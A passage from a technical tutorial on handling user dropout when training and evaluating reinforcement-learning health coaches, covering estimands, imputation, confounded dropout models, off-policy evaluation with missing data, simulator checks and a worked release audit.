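The best solution is to keep measuring people after they leave, for instance through a tracker they still wear. If following all 40 leavers is too expensive, the team can contact a random sample. Suppose the team reaches 10 of them and finds an average gain of 0.5. Using that figure for all 40 gives the pushy policy a score of 5.4. If only half of those contacted reply, the people who reply may be the ones who kept walking, which would make the score too high.

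Measurement is easier when it doesn't depend on the coaching. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of a trial registry entry, describes a randomised trial of Oralytics with 230 participants and a listed start date of January 2026. All participants are to record their brushing with the electric toothbrush and an app, but only one group receives coaching. The other group will show how people brush without a coach. That is probably a better guide to what happens after someone quits than a score of zero. But the trial still won't measure the brushing of anyone who stops using the electric toothbrush.

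*Multiple imputation* is the usual statistical alternative. The analyst uses a model fitted to the existing data to draw several plausible values for each missing outcome, repeats the analysis with each set of values, and combines the results. The margin of error then includes some of the uncertainty about the missing outcomes.

This represents uncertainty better than a single recorded value, but the result depends on whose data the model uses. If the model is fitted to all 60 active users without information on who is a low responder, it will assign the leavers an average gain of 8.67. The pushy policy then scores 8.67, as if the leavers had never enrolled. If the model includes that information, it assigns them a gain of 2, the same as carrying the last gain forward. It can predict that gains fade after people leave only if some leavers still supplied data or the modeller assumes that gains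 fade.

For training, the average of the imputed values is usually enough, because the algorithm maximises expected reward. The spread matters when a team compares finished policies. If there are no data from leavers, the modeller should train and test policies with several values of k and check whether the ranking changes.

### Two questions about the same programme

These methods give different results partly because they estimate different quantities. The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug trials, addressed this in ICH E9(R1), a guideline adopted in 2019. Under the guideline, researchers should define the *estimand*, the exact quantity a trial is meant to estimate, before they choose a statistical method. The definition covers the treatments, the population, the outcome, how to summarise the outcome, and how to handle *intercurrent events*, which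 happen after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists.

Dropout is an intercurrent event. A person who quits the walking app still takes steps the following week, and the researcher has to decide whether to count them in the outcome. Loss to follow-up is a missing-data problem, because the researcher may know which steps to count but has no record of them.

Two of the guideline's five strategies for intercurrent events are especially useful here. The *treatment policy* strategy estimates the outcome for everyone offered the programme, including those who drop out. (The "policy" here is the decision to offer the treatment.) The *hypothetical* strategy estimates what the outcome would have been if nobody had left. If leavers return to their old habits, the pushy policy scores 5.2 under the first strategy and 6 under the second. The difference of 0.8 is the benefit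 lost through dropout.

Developers should train a coach on the first question, since real users can leave, but the second can still help them decide what to improve. If a programme would work well with no dropout, they should work on keeping people; otherwise, they should improve the coaching first.

The hypothetical question "if nobody had left" also needs to specify why people would have stayed. They might have walked different amounts if the app had paid them to stay than if it had kept them by sending fewer messages. Imputing leavers' outcomes from active users assumes that leavers would have responded like similar people who stayed, which is doubtful for someone who left because the messages had stopped working.

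Recording zero for someone who left can be a prediction that their steps return to their usual level, which data could contradict. It can also be a decision to count leaving as a failure whatever the person does next, which the guideline calls a *composite* strategy. A team should state which it means, because only the prediction would change if a follow-up survey found leavers still walking more than usual.

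### What it costs to count everyone

Counting everyone makes the effect of a programme harder to detect. If 40% of the coached group leave before they gain anything, the average effect is only 60% of its size among those who stay. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people. Large trials can still detect the smaller effect. Eysenbach cites Jean-François Etter's comparison of two online programmes for quitting smoking, which enrolled 11,969 people and found significant differences even though only 35% of them responded. Few trials of learning coaches are close to that size.

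A similar problem affects the learning algorithm. The Oralytics app held a schedule of prompts for up to 70 days, so someone who stopped opening it could still receive them. After two weeks without a new schedule, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. If that person had also stopped using the toothbrush, the data would show zero seconds of brushing with or without a prompt. If prompts add 20 seconds for active users and 30% of the data come from people who have stopped using both the app and the toothbrush, the estimated average effect is 14 seconds, and detecting it takes about twice as much data as detecting a 20-second effect.

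Including recent app use in the state, as Oralytics does, can reduce this dilution without excluding anyone. The algorithm can then learn that prompts work for people who open the app and do little for people who don't. People who left still count in the average, but they have less influence on the estimated effect for everyone else.

A recorded zero can also be an arbitrary exit penalty. If a walking coach's reward counts only extra steps, zero means that someone has returned to their usual level, but if it counts all steps, zero means that they have stopped walking. Oralytics scores seconds of brushing, so a zero means that the person has stopped brushing. Someone might brush for 100 seconds per session with the electric toothbrush, then go back to an ordinary one and brush for 80 seconds. With 70 sessions left, the recorded loss would be 7,000 seconds and the real loss 1,400. This has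 little effect on a bandit, but an algorithm that plans ahead would give far too much weight to preventing the exit.

Recording zero for everyone who leaves could encourage the coach to pressure people to stay when they would do better to leave. Suppose a user gains 10 units a week and has formed a lasting habit by week 4 of a twelve-week programme. If they leave and the modeller records zero for the remaining eight weeks, the coach loses 80 units of reward, although the user loses no benefit. The coach would score higher by holding their attention with badges and streaks, even if the distraction cut their gain to 3 units a week. The recorded gain over those weeks would then be 24 instead of 0, while the real gain would fall from 80 to 24. Measuring what people do after leaving, or giving a separate exit state to those who leave because they have reached their goal (e-attainers), would reduce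 this pressure.

Gonzalez and colleagues expect a related problem in LowSalt4Life 2. By the last month, participants may have learned to choose low-salt food without opening the app. They would then score zero despite having learned what the trial was meant to teach. The bandit would probably send them fewer notifications, even though reminders might still help them keep the habit. The team accepted this because too many notifications are also a burden. A planning algorithm with the same reward might instead keep prompting these people to open the app.

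### How a run-in period brings survivor selection back

Eysenbach was also worried about the opposite error. When most people leave early, an average over everyone enrolled underestimates how much the programme helps those who continue to use it. He proposed a "run-in and withdrawal" design to estimate both:

1. Randomise people to the programme or a comparison group, and wait until those who don't want to use the programme have left.
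2. Compare everyone originally assigned to each group. This gives the cautious, intention-to-treat estimate.
3. Randomise the remaining users of the programme again, so that half continue and half lose access.
4. Compare these two halves. This estimates the effect on people who actually use the programme.

He acknowledged that the design works only under strict conditions. Attrition must have almost stopped in a stable "hardcore" group, and the effect must disappear when the programme does, as might happen with a tool for emailing a doctor. A course that teaches people something would fail the second condition, and a walking coach might too. If people keep walking after they lose the app, the two halves will look alike, and the coach will seem useless even if it created the habit.

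Even when these conditions hold, the second comparison is a bad way to choose between policies. Suppose a team runs the whole design once for the gentle policy and once for the pushy one, and people who lose access return to their old habits. After the run-in, the gentle policy still has all 100 users, and its second comparison shows an effect of 6. The pushy policy has 60 users left, and its second comparison shows 8.67.

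Both estimates are correct for the people they include, and both analyses can count everyone in the second randomisation. But the pushy policy caused 40 people to leave before that randomisation. Multiplying its effect by the share of enrolled users who reached the second stage gives 0.6 × 8.67 = 5.2, which is the policy's score when leavers are recorded as zeros.

A run-in causes less trouble if it is the same for every policy and ends before the policies differ. In LowSalt4Life 2, participants in the notification group first spend two months under a fixed rule that sends a notification at 80% of arrivals. The team then randomises them to continue with that rule or switch to a learned policy. Neither option caused the exits in the first two months, so a comparison limited to users who remained at that point would still start fairly. It would need to count everyone randomised the second time,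 including those who left later.

The result would still apply only to people who had tolerated two months of frequent notifications. Oralytics had a much milder filter. Staff registered participants only after the toothbrush had recorded at least one successful session, which excluded people who couldn't get the equipment working, but this happened before the coach sent anything. If a developer wants to use a policy from a new user's first day, the simulated cohort also has to start on that day and include the people a run-in would have removed.

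## Using a dropout model fitted under one policy to predict another

Even when a simulated cohort includes everyone, the simulator has to predict responses to a coach that none of the real users had. Its dropout hazards come from logs collected under an earlier coach. That coach's rule is the *logging policy*, and the new rule whose effects the developer wants to predict is the *target policy*. A dropout model can predict exits accurately under the logging policy and still get the direction of the target policy's effect wrong.

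### When the coach messages the people most likely to leave

Suppose an app has 100 fragile users, who have a 30% chance of leaving this week if they get no message, and 100 steady users, who have a 5% chance. A message halves that chance for both groups. The old coach tended to message people who seemed to be struggling, so it reached 80 of the fragile users and 20 of the steady ones.

| | Messaged | Of whom leave | Not messaged | Of whom leave |
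|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 80 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| Steady | 20 | 0.5 | 80 | 4 |
| Together | 100 | 12.5 | 100 | 10 |

If the logs don't record which users are fragile, messages seem to drive people away, since 12.5% of users leave after a message and 10% leave without one. This is *confounding*, because fragility affects both who gets a message and who leaves.

A model with these two hazards works well as long as the old coach stays in charge. It predicts 22.5 exits among the 200 users, which is correct. Testing it on users held out from the fitting would not reveal the problem, because the old coach chose their messages too. The errors appear when the policy changes:

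| Target policy | Predicted hazard | True hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Message everyone | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Message nobody | 10% | 17.5% |

A coach trained on this simulator would stop sending messages, and twice as many people would leave as under a coach that messaged everyone.

If the logs record who is fragile, the modeller can compare users of the same type and recover the true effect. A rough measure of fragility helps much less. Suppose a questionnaire classifies 80% of each type correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to who got a message. Comparing users with the same questionnaire result, then averaging over the two results, gives a hazard of 11.5% with messages and 12.0% without. The estimated effect now has the right sign, but it is only a small fraction of the true benefit.

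### Coach messages in Pedersen's dropout model

This difficulty arises on the Danish lifestyle platform that Pedersen and colleagues studied. Their model predicted dropout with 89% precision, meaning that 89% of the patients it flagged did drop out. That figure is hard to judge without the overall dropout rate, because if 80% of all patients dropped out, flagging patients at random would have 80% precision. According to Moshe and colleagues, the most significant predictors were the number of messages from the health coach, two weeks of inactivity, and the provider of the programme.

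Such a model can help a clinic decide whom to phone. To use it in a simulator, one would need to know why the message count predicts dropout, and there are several possible reasons:

- Messages may encourage patients to stay.
- Coaches may write more to patients who write back, and those patients would have stayed anyway.
- Patients who stay longer have more time to receive messages, even ones they never read.
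- Coaches may write more to patients who are going quiet, which would make messages look harmful.

Only the first of these is a reason for a new coach to send more messages. The back-pain programme that Moshe and colleagues studied shows how easily the others can arise. Its coaches sent written feedback after each completed module, and the study defined dropout as completing fewer than six modules. The number of feedback messages was therefore nearly the same as the number of modules completed, and would have predicted dropout almost perfectly. Moshe and colleagues avoided this by using only data available when a user finished the first module.

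Their accuracy was modest. Given a random dropout and a random completer, their best model assigned the dropout the higher risk 72% of the time, compared with 70% using baseline traits alone and 61% using usage data alone. Each extra day a user took to finish the first module was associated with 5% higher odds of dropping out, or about 63% higher odds for ten extra days. A simulator that treated this association as causal would reward a coach for rushing people through the first module, although slow users may be short of time.

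Pedersen's second predictor, two weeks of inactivity, is already half of the four weeks that defined dropout on the platform. A reminder on day 13 that produced a single click would reset this predictor, whether or not the patient intended to continue. The third predictor, the provider, probably reflects a mixture of staff, patients and local habits, only some of which an automated coach would replace.

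### Two models that agree until the policy changes

Even if the modeller has dealt with confounding and knows exactly what a new policy does this week, the effect on later weeks depends on why the hazard falls over time. In the earlier cohort of 16,000 users, half with a weekly hazard of 40% and half with 5%, sorting lowers the group's hazard from 22.5% in week 1 to 18.5% in week 2. A model in which all users are alike and the hazard depends only on how many weeks they have used the app can reproduce this attrition curve exactly.

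Now suppose a new policy prevents every exit in week 1 and changes nothing afterwards:

| | Hazard in week 2 | Still active after week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 18.5% | 4,340 |
| New policy, two types of user | 22.5% | 4,579 |
| New policy, hazard tied to weeks of use | 18.5% | 5,600 |

With two types of user, the policy only postpones departures, because all the users who are likely to quit are still there at the start of week 2 and begin leaving then. If the hazard depends on weeks of use instead, everyone is past the week with the highest dropout risk. This second model predicts more than five times as many extra users at week 12 as the first, so the choice of model could decide whether the new policy is worth its cost.

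A pilot of the new policy could reliably distinguish between the two predictions, but it would need around 800 users. With 75 users, the standard error of the week-2 hazard is about 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the predictions.

### From logs to a prediction

These examples suggest a procedure:

1. Randomise some of the old coach's choices, and store the probability of each choice.
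2. List the situations in which the new policy will act and the actions it will take, then count how often each combination occurs in the logs.
3. Where there are enough cases, estimate the hazards under the new policy by reweighting the logs.
4. Where there are too few, simulate a range of hazards instead of one value.
5. Run a randomised pilot of the new policy, refit the model with its data, and repeat the steps.

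#### Randomise every week

In the first example, choosing by coin toss whom to message would have revealed the true hazards of 8.75% and 17.5%. Repeating the toss every week is better than assigning people once to a messaged or an unmessaged group. Suppose the modeller assigns the fragile and steady users once, in equal numbers, and messages continue to halve each person's hazard. In week 1 the messaged group has half the hazard of the unmessaged group. By week 12 it has 82% of the unmessaged group's hazard, because messages have kept more of its fragile users, while most of the fragile users in the unmessaged group have left. A modeller who fitted a separate effect for each week would conclude that messages stop working. With a new toss each week, the messaged and unmessaged groups always contain the same mix of users, so the ratio of their hazards stays at one half.

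#### Reweight with stored probabilities

The odds don't have to be even. Suppose the old coach messaged each fragile user with probability 0.8 and each steady user with probability 0.2, and stored these numbers. To predict what happens if everyone gets a message, the modeller gives each messaged user a weight of one divided by that user's probability of being messaged:

12 × 1/0.8 + 0.5 × 1/0.2 = 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 exits among 200 users

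This is the correct 8.75%. The modeller doesn't need to know who was fragile or why the coach chose those probabilities. A rule without randomness has no such probabilities to store, and the modeller can only model a human coach's choices from what the logs contain.

Very small probabilities give very large weights. For Oralytics, the tooth-brushing app, Trella kept the probability of a message between 0.35 and 0.75 so that researchers could use the data for such analyses afterwards. This limits the weight of any single decision to 4. The planned ADAPT trial for cardiac patients allows probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the algorithm more freedom but permits weights of up to 10.

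#### Check sequences as well as single actions

Randomising each action does not guarantee that every pattern of actions occurs. The trial behind the ADAPT simulator randomised activity suggestions twice a day with even odds. Counting only the twelve decisions from Monday to Saturday, a participant would receive all twelve suggestions in about one week out of 4,096. The simulator's data cover 28 participants and 336 person-weeks, so they probably contain no such week. Only about six or seven weeks would contain ten or more suggestions. The data are therefore informative about adding one suggestion to an ordinary week, but provide almost no information about a coach that sends one at every opportunity.

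Simple reweighting also fails over a whole programme, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. If each decision had a 50% chance of sending a message, a user who happened to receive a message at all twelve decisions would count as 4,096 people in an estimate for an always-message policy. A model can avoid this if its state summarises the past well enough. If the hazard depends on the number of messages in the last week and on today's action, the modeller needs enough cases of each combination rather than whole histories that match the new policy. The resulting estimate is more stable but relies on the chosen summary.

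#### Give ranges for what the logs cannot show

Suppose the old coach never wrote to anyone who had been silent for ten days, and the new one will. The logs contain no information about how those people react to a message. If they make up 15% of the person-weeks under the new policy, and the hazard in the other 85% is 8%, the overall hazard could be anywhere from 6.8% to 21.8%. If the modeller assumes that a message at most doubles or halves these people's usual hazard of 20%, the range narrows to between 8.3% and 12.8%.

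Ranges also show how little a modeller can learn from confounded logs. In the first example, without randomisation or a record of who is fragile, the modeller knows nothing for certain about how the 100 unmessaged users would have reacted to a message. If the new coach messages everyone, the hazard could be anything from 6.25% to 56.25%. If it messages nobody, the range is 5% to 55%. Assuming that messages never make anyone more likely to leave narrows the range to 6.25%–11.25% for messaging everyone and 11.25%–55% for messaging nobody. The narrower ranges still contain the true values, but the assumption alone guarantees that messaging everyone is no worse than messaging nobody, and a modeller worried about annoying people should not take it for granted.

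The pilot should fill the most important gaps first. It should also keep some users on the old policy, since a season or a change in advertising can alter the dropout hazard for everyone. Refitting the model matters even if the pilot goes well, because the new policy will retain different users and put them in situations that were rare under the old one.

### Off-policy evaluation when records stop early

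*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a target policy's value from a logging policy's data. It is harder when some records stop early for reasons that are missing from the data. Wang and colleagues address this with the weights described in the section on truncation, which require an estimate of the probability that a record stops at each point. In the difficult case, this probability depends on the next reward and state, which are missing if the record has stopped. Earlier work had proved that the probability then can't be estimated from the data alone, even if the modeller knows the general form of every equation.

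Wang and colleagues therefore require a *shadow variable*. This is something recorded for everyone that helps to predict the outcome, but has no bearing on whether the record stops once the outcome, state and action are known. For a walking app, rain might serve. Suppose that people have either a good or a bad week of walking, and that their records are more likely to stop in a bad week. The app starts with 100 users in a dry region and 100 in a rainy one, and afterwards the log shows:

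| | Good weeks recorded | Bad weeks recorded | Records stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 54 | 20 | 26 |
| Rainy | 27 | 35 | 38 |

Let q be the chance of keeping the record after a good week and p the chance after a bad one. If rain affects only the walking, the same q and p apply in both regions:

54/q + 20/p = 100

27/q + 35/p = 100

The solution is q = 0.9 and p = 0.5. So 90 of the 200 users (45%) had a good week, although 60% of the recorded weeks were good. With only one region, there would be one equation and two unknowns.

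The result holds only if rain has no direct effect on the records. If rain directly ended 5% of the records that would otherwise have survived, the estimate would be 41% instead of 45%. If it ended 20%, the equations would give q = 1.35, which is impossible, so the modeller would at least notice the problem. Weather is a questionable choice for a walking app anyway, because Carrot Rewards users took much longer to return from breaks in places with long winters.

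#### Results with the sepsis records

In the sepsis test from the section on truncation, Wang and colleagues used a patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness as the shadow variable, and their deletion rule depended on the next score. For a patient whose other readings were favourable, the chance of losing the rest of the record at each four-hour step was about 31% if the next score was good and 9% if it was not. Besides the existing treatment policy, they evaluated three policies that reinforcement learning had produced:

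| Learned policy | Complete records | After deletions, unweighted | After deletions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling DQN | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| BCQ | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

The weights corrected nearly all of the error. But all three columns rank the policies in the same order, so a team that only wanted to pick the best one would have made the same choice without the weights. In addition, the standard errors after the deletions were between 0.7 and 0.8, far larger than the differences between the policies.

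The deletion rule guaranteed that the previous score was a valid shadow variable. In a real hospital, doctors may consider whether a patient is improving before discharging them, and then the previous score affects discharge even when the current one is known. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of missingness cannot be determined from the data, so the choice has to rest on knowledge of the setting.

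As before, a modeller should use these weights only for records that end while the user continues, not for exits.

#### Ratings that users skip

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) addresses a milder problem, in which the reward is sometimes missing but the next state is always recorded. For example, a walker might skip a survey about how the day went but still open the app the next morning. If people are more likely to skip the survey after a bad day, the average of the answers will be too high.

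The method uses the next state itself as the shadow variable. It looks for a *bridge function*, b, which turns the state, action and next state into a substitute reward that is right on average:

E[b(S, A, S′) | R, S, A] = R

Suppose a good day counts as 1 and a bad day as 0. Among people who answered the survey, 80% open the app the morning after a good day and 40% after a bad one. The bridge function then has to satisfy

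0.8 × b(opens) + 0.2 × b(doesn't open) = 1

0.4 × b(opens) + 0.6 × b(doesn't open) = 0

so b is 1.5 for someone who opens the app and −1 for someone who doesn't. Neither number is a possible rating, but the errors cancel across users. If 100 of 200 users had a good day, and 90 of those and 50 of the others answered, the answers alone suggest that 64% had a good day. Of the 60 who skipped the survey, 28 open the app the next morning and 32 don't, which adds 28 × 1.5 − 32 = 10. The corrected total is 100 of 200, or 50%.

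This needs no separate model of who skips surveys and no extra measurement. But it requires the next state to be informative about the reward. If 62% opened the app after a good day and 58% after a bad one, the two substitute values would be 25 apart, and small errors in the percentages would cause large errors in the result. It also requires that skipping depend on the day's rating and not on what happens next. Someone who has already decided to quit might violate this assumption by skipping both the survey and the next morning's visit.

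In simulations with eight decisions per person and 20% to 80% of rewards missing, the method had the lowest error of the five that Wei and colleagues compared. It also had the least bias in a test on sepsis records with rewards removed artificially. One of the other methods adapted Wang and colleagues' weights, which they had designed for records that stop altogether, so the comparison is little evidence of how well those weights work on such records. The sepsis test also excluded patients with fewer than ten recorded time steps, who are the closest equivalent of users who leave.

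The proof also requires the target policy to be close to the logging policy, and the permitted difference shrinks as the programme goes on. A new coach that always messages is twice as likely to send each message as an old coach that messaged at random half of the time. The guaranteed limit on the error then grows by a factor of at least 64 over twelve decisions, and by about 10²¹ over the 140 decisions of Oralytics. The estimate might still be good, but the theory no longer gives a reason to expect it. Wei and colleagues leave to future work how the results change when the assumptions fail.

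### Three sources for simulated users

How much of this a modeller can do depends on where the simulated users come from:

| Source | Coach's actions in the data | Exits in the data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics' earlier brushing study | None | Recorded as missed brushing | What messages do |
| ADAPT's earlier walking trial | Randomised | None | Who leaves, and when |
| Text from a language model | Any the developer describes | Any the developer asks for | That the text matches real behaviour |

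For the first Oralytics simulator, Trella used the brushing records of 32 people over 28 days. Brushing varied so much between people that a single model fitted badly, so the team fitted a separate one for each person. None of the 32 had received messages from a coach, so reweighting the data could not show what effect messages have. The team instead asked experts for plausible effects and followed two rules of thumb: a message should matter no more than factors such as the time of day, and its effect should vary between people about as much as the effects of those factors do. They then tested candidate algorithms with message effects that were the same for everyone or varied between people, and with brushing habits that stayed the same or drifted.

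This is a reasonable way to choose an algorithm that performs well under several assumptions. The same candidate, a linear model that pooled data from all users, had the highest average reward in all four environments. But these environments contain no evidence on whether messages make people leave.

The simulated drift also relies on an implicit assumption that engagement will decay more slowly in the planned trial than it did in the study. The team rescaled time so that a trend fitted over the study's 28 days spread over the trial's 70 days. If people's brushing continued to decline at the original daily rate, the total decline would be about two and a half times as large as simulated.

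The ADAPT simulator has much better information about the coach's actions because Liu and colleagues built it on a trial that randomised activity suggestions. Confounding of the kind in the first example should therefore not affect the estimated immediate effects of a suggestion. To check the fit, they simulated each of the 28 participants 100 times and counted how many of the real measurements fell within the middle 95% of simulated values. The average was 89.9% for step counts, 92.7% for weekly feelings about exercise, and 97.7% for app use, tracker wear and daily surveys. This shows that the simulator roughly reproduces data from people who received suggestions at random. It is weaker evidence that the simulator would do so under a learned policy that sends many more suggestions or concentrates them on certain days.

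Dropout is missing because nobody in the data left. A modeller could add a dropout hazard that rises as a simulated user finds the app less useful, but would have to take the strength of that link from another study or try a range of guesses.

Liu and colleagues tested the fitted effect of suggestions, which was medium-sized, as well as a small and a large effect. Their standard planning algorithm did no better than random suggestions at any effect size. The only algorithm that did better also divided each week's reward among the individual suggestions, and its advantage was clear only when the effect was large.

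Both teams used data from the same few people to build the simulator and to initialize the algorithms tested in it. When Trella did this with the brushing data, the algorithms hardly needed to learn anything to do well. Liu and colleagues dealt with this problem by excluding each participant's own data when initializing the algorithm for that simulated participant.

A language model is a third possible source. A developer can describe a user and a message, have the model predict that user's reaction, and collect thousands of answers in a day. These can fill every gap in the logs, including actions that no coach has tried. But the answers don't come from a logging policy, so they provide no probabilities to reweight by and no counts that separate well-supported predictions from guesses. If the model overstates how much people mind a second message, generating ten thousand samples will make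 the estimate very precise without correcting the error.

Generated users are therefore most useful as a source of candidate behaviours that the modeller can add to the range of simulators, such as a user who tolerates reminders until a stressful week and then deletes the app. Before trusting the generated dropout hazards, the modeller should test the language model's predictions of the dropout rate in each arm of a randomised trial whose results it could not have seen in training. Matching only the overall attrition curve would not be enough.

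## Checking the simulator and the trained policy before real users meet them

A simulator fitted to real logs can match the overall attrition curve for the wrong reasons. Checking the simulator before the policy makes sense, because the policy's results mean little if the simulated users don't behave like real ones.

### Run the old coach on users kept out of the fitting

The modeller sets some real users aside, fits the simulator to the rest, and runs the old coach on simulated copies of the users set aside. The simulated and real attrition curves should match, both overall and within groups defined by traits recorded at enrolment. Suppose the shares of 400 such users still active after twelve weeks are:

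| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Exercised regularly before joining (200) | 55% | 41% |
| Did not (200) | 25% | 39% |
| Everyone | 40% | 40% |

Each share measured in real users has a standard error of about 3 to 4 percentage points, so gaps of 14 points are unlikely to be due to chance. This simulator matches the number of users who drop out but hardly distinguishes users who are likely to leave from those who aren't.

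The modeller should run the old coach's rule rather than feed in the recorded messages. Those messages often stop when a user leaves, so a simulator given them could get the exit date from the log instead of predicting it.

*UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, has simulators predict the next action from each recorded state and also lets them run freely. Both tests are useful for dropout. If next-week predictions are accurate but the free-running attrition curve drifts from the real one, the simulated states are probably wrong. For example, simulated users may open the app too often.

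Predicting the results of a later trial is harder than predicting held-out users from the same trial. In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task with HeartSteps. They built a simulator from national tracker data and two trials with heart patients in Seattle, then compared its step counts with those of 79 overweight adults in a later trial in Southern California. For all six traits they tested, including age, stress and employment, the simulator correctly predicted which group walked more.

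However, its simulated users were too alike. On two measures of how people's activity patterns differ, their spread was only about 30% of that among real users, and simpler simulators reached 12% or less. These tests covered steps and not exits, but if exit hazards also varied too little, a simulator would underestimate sorting.

Xu and colleagues also scored samples of the real data against the full real dataset, which shows how good a score can get with samples of that size. A modeller can do the same with attrition curves by comparing two random halves of the held-out users.

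### Check the weekly hazards

To check calibration, the modeller groups person-weeks by predicted hazard and counts the exits in each group. If 500 person-weeks have a predicted hazard of about 10%, about 50 should end in an exit, give or take 13. Eighty exits would mean the model underestimates these users' risk of dropping out. Gonzalez and colleagues used the same method to check whether LowSalt4Life 2 sent notifications as often as its algorithm specified. Three of their groups deviated significantly, which the team judged acceptable.

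The *time-dependent Brier score* also tests whether a model can tell leavers from stayers. For week t, it is the average of

(outcome − S(t))²

where the outcome is 1 if the user is still active after week t and 0 if not, and S(t) is the predicted chance of being active. A perfect score is 0, and predicting 0.5 for everyone gives 0.25.

Censored users have no known outcome for later weeks, so the usual version of the Brier score, given in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019), gives more weight to users whose outcomes are known. If G(t) is the chance that a record has not been censored by week t, a user still active after week t gets a weight of 1/G(t). A user who left in week T gets 1/G(T−), where G(T−) is the same chance just before the exit. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) estimates G with a Kaplan-Meier curve that treats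 censoring as the event and exits as censored.

Take the ten walkers from the section on hazard models, and score predictions for week 3. Three left in the first two weeks, two records stopped after week 2, one user left in week 3, and four stayed. Seven users were active at the end of week 2 and five of them remained under observation, so G is 5/7 from then on. The three early leavers have a weight of 1 each, and the last five users have a weight of 1.4 each, which makes ten in total. A model that predicts 0.56 for everyone, which is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, scores

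(4.4 × 0.56² + 5.6 × 0.44²) / 10 = 0.246

Here 4.4 is the total weight of the leavers and 5.6 that of the stayers. A model that predicts 0.8 for the four who stayed and 0.3 for the four who left scores 0.062. Predicting 0.9 for everyone scores 0.362, which is worse than always predicting 0.5.

A single Kaplan-Meier curve is well calibrated but treats everyone alike, so a fitted model that scores no better does not usefully distinguish between individuals. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025), a tutorial on loan defaults, averages the score over time and can give some periods more weight. Such weighting would suit an app that loses most of its users early.

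The weights have the same weakness as those used to estimate hazards. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that the Kaplan-Meier estimate of G can be biased when censoring is related to leaving. The hazard model and the score used to test it could then both be wrong.

### Refit the model to its own output

The section on truncation used simulated exits to test an estimate of a constant hazard. The same test should cover the whole procedure, including the gap rule. The simulator produces a log of app visits. The modeller then cuts some records short, dates the exits with the gap rule, and refits the hazard model.

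Suppose each message in the past week truly adds 0.10 to the log-odds of leaving. Over 200 simulated logs of the same size as the real one, the estimates should average about 0.10, and about 190 of the 95% confidence intervals should contain that value. If the estimates average 0.04, the procedure misses most of the effect, perhaps because a gap rule puts exits in the wrong week. If they average 0.10 but range from −0.2 to 0.4, the code works but the real log is too small to measure the effect, so the modeller should train the coach with a range of values for it.

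### A filled-in audit

Suppose a team has trained a new coach for a twelve-week walking programme and tests it on 1,000 simulated users. Half are high responders, who gain 10 under either coach, in hundreds of steps a day, and half are low responders, who gain 2. Using the app without any messages adds 4 and 1. People who leave gain nothing. All results and limits in this table are invented, and the rewards are for week 12:

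| Check | Result | Limit set in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users still active under the old coach | Regular exercisers: 73% simulated, 70% real. Others: 55% simulated, 54% real | Within 5 points | Pass |
| Brier score at week 12 | 0.19, against 0.24 for a single curve | Better than a single curve | Pass |
| Recovery of the message effect | 188 of 200 intervals contain the true value | At least 180 | Pass |
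| Low responders who leave | 410 of 500, against 220 under the old coach | No more than under the old coach | Fail |
| Active-user and enrolled-user rewards | Active: 8.43, up from 6.50. Enrolled: 3.88, down from 4.16 | Both favour the same coach | Fail |
| Low responders who leave, after retraining | No link: 390, against 190. Opposite link: 370, against 160 | No more than under the old coach | Fail |
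| Average gain of enrolled low responders | 0.36, against 0.54 if the coach never sends anything | At least as high | Fail |

The simulator passes its checks, but the coach does not. Counting exits by responder group requires a simulator, because only a simulator stores each user's true gain, even for people who leave on the first day.

The old coach keeps 360 high responders and 280 low responders, while the new one keeps 370 and 90. The new coach therefore looks better on the active-user reward and worse on the enrolled-user reward. The team should hold the release until it can explain this reversal. The cause may be harmless, such as zeros recorded for e-attainers who have kept their gains.

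A coach can be unsafe even without a reversal. If the new coach also raised the high responders' gain from 10 to 11, the enrolled-user reward would be 4.25 and the new coach would score higher on both rewards, but it would still lose 410 low responders.

In the main simulated cohort, low responders are more likely to leave from the start, so a coach might reasonably spend less effort on them. To test whether this assumed link explains the losses, the team retrains the coach on a cohort with no link between response and dropout, and on another in which high responders leave more easily. The retrained coach still loses more than twice as many low responders as the old coach, so the link is not the explanation. If the losses had appeared in only one cohort, the decision would have depended on a correlation that nobody has measured. The unit tests for hidden incentives can help show whether the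 training procedure causes the losses.

The last check compares the new coach with one that never sends anything. Across all users, the new coach earns a much higher reward (3.88 against 1.59), but low responders would be better off if it sent nothing. This comparison can also reveal a fault in the simulator. If no users drop out when the coach sends nothing, as in StepCountJITAI, the simulator is missing the ordinary reasons people leave.

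Liu and colleagues compared each candidate algorithm for ADAPT with never sending suggestions, using the same simulated participants each time to reduce noise. They also reported when each algorithm sent suggestions. Their standard algorithm hardly changed its sending probabilities, which helps explain why it did no better than random suggestions. The version that did better had moved suggestions towards the morning.

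### How much a passed audit is worth

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that a simulator built for evaluation should mainly be judged by whether it helps identify the better system. Realistic behaviour is only indirect evidence that it does. Xu and colleagues tested how realistic their simulator was and left its use in choosing algorithms to a future trial.

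Zhao's September 2026 review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a policy on six rungs: formulating the problem, checking what the data can identify, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study, and monitoring after launch. Most published work is retrospective, and Zhao warns that a high score in such work is not evidence of better care. The invented audit consists mostly of stress tests.

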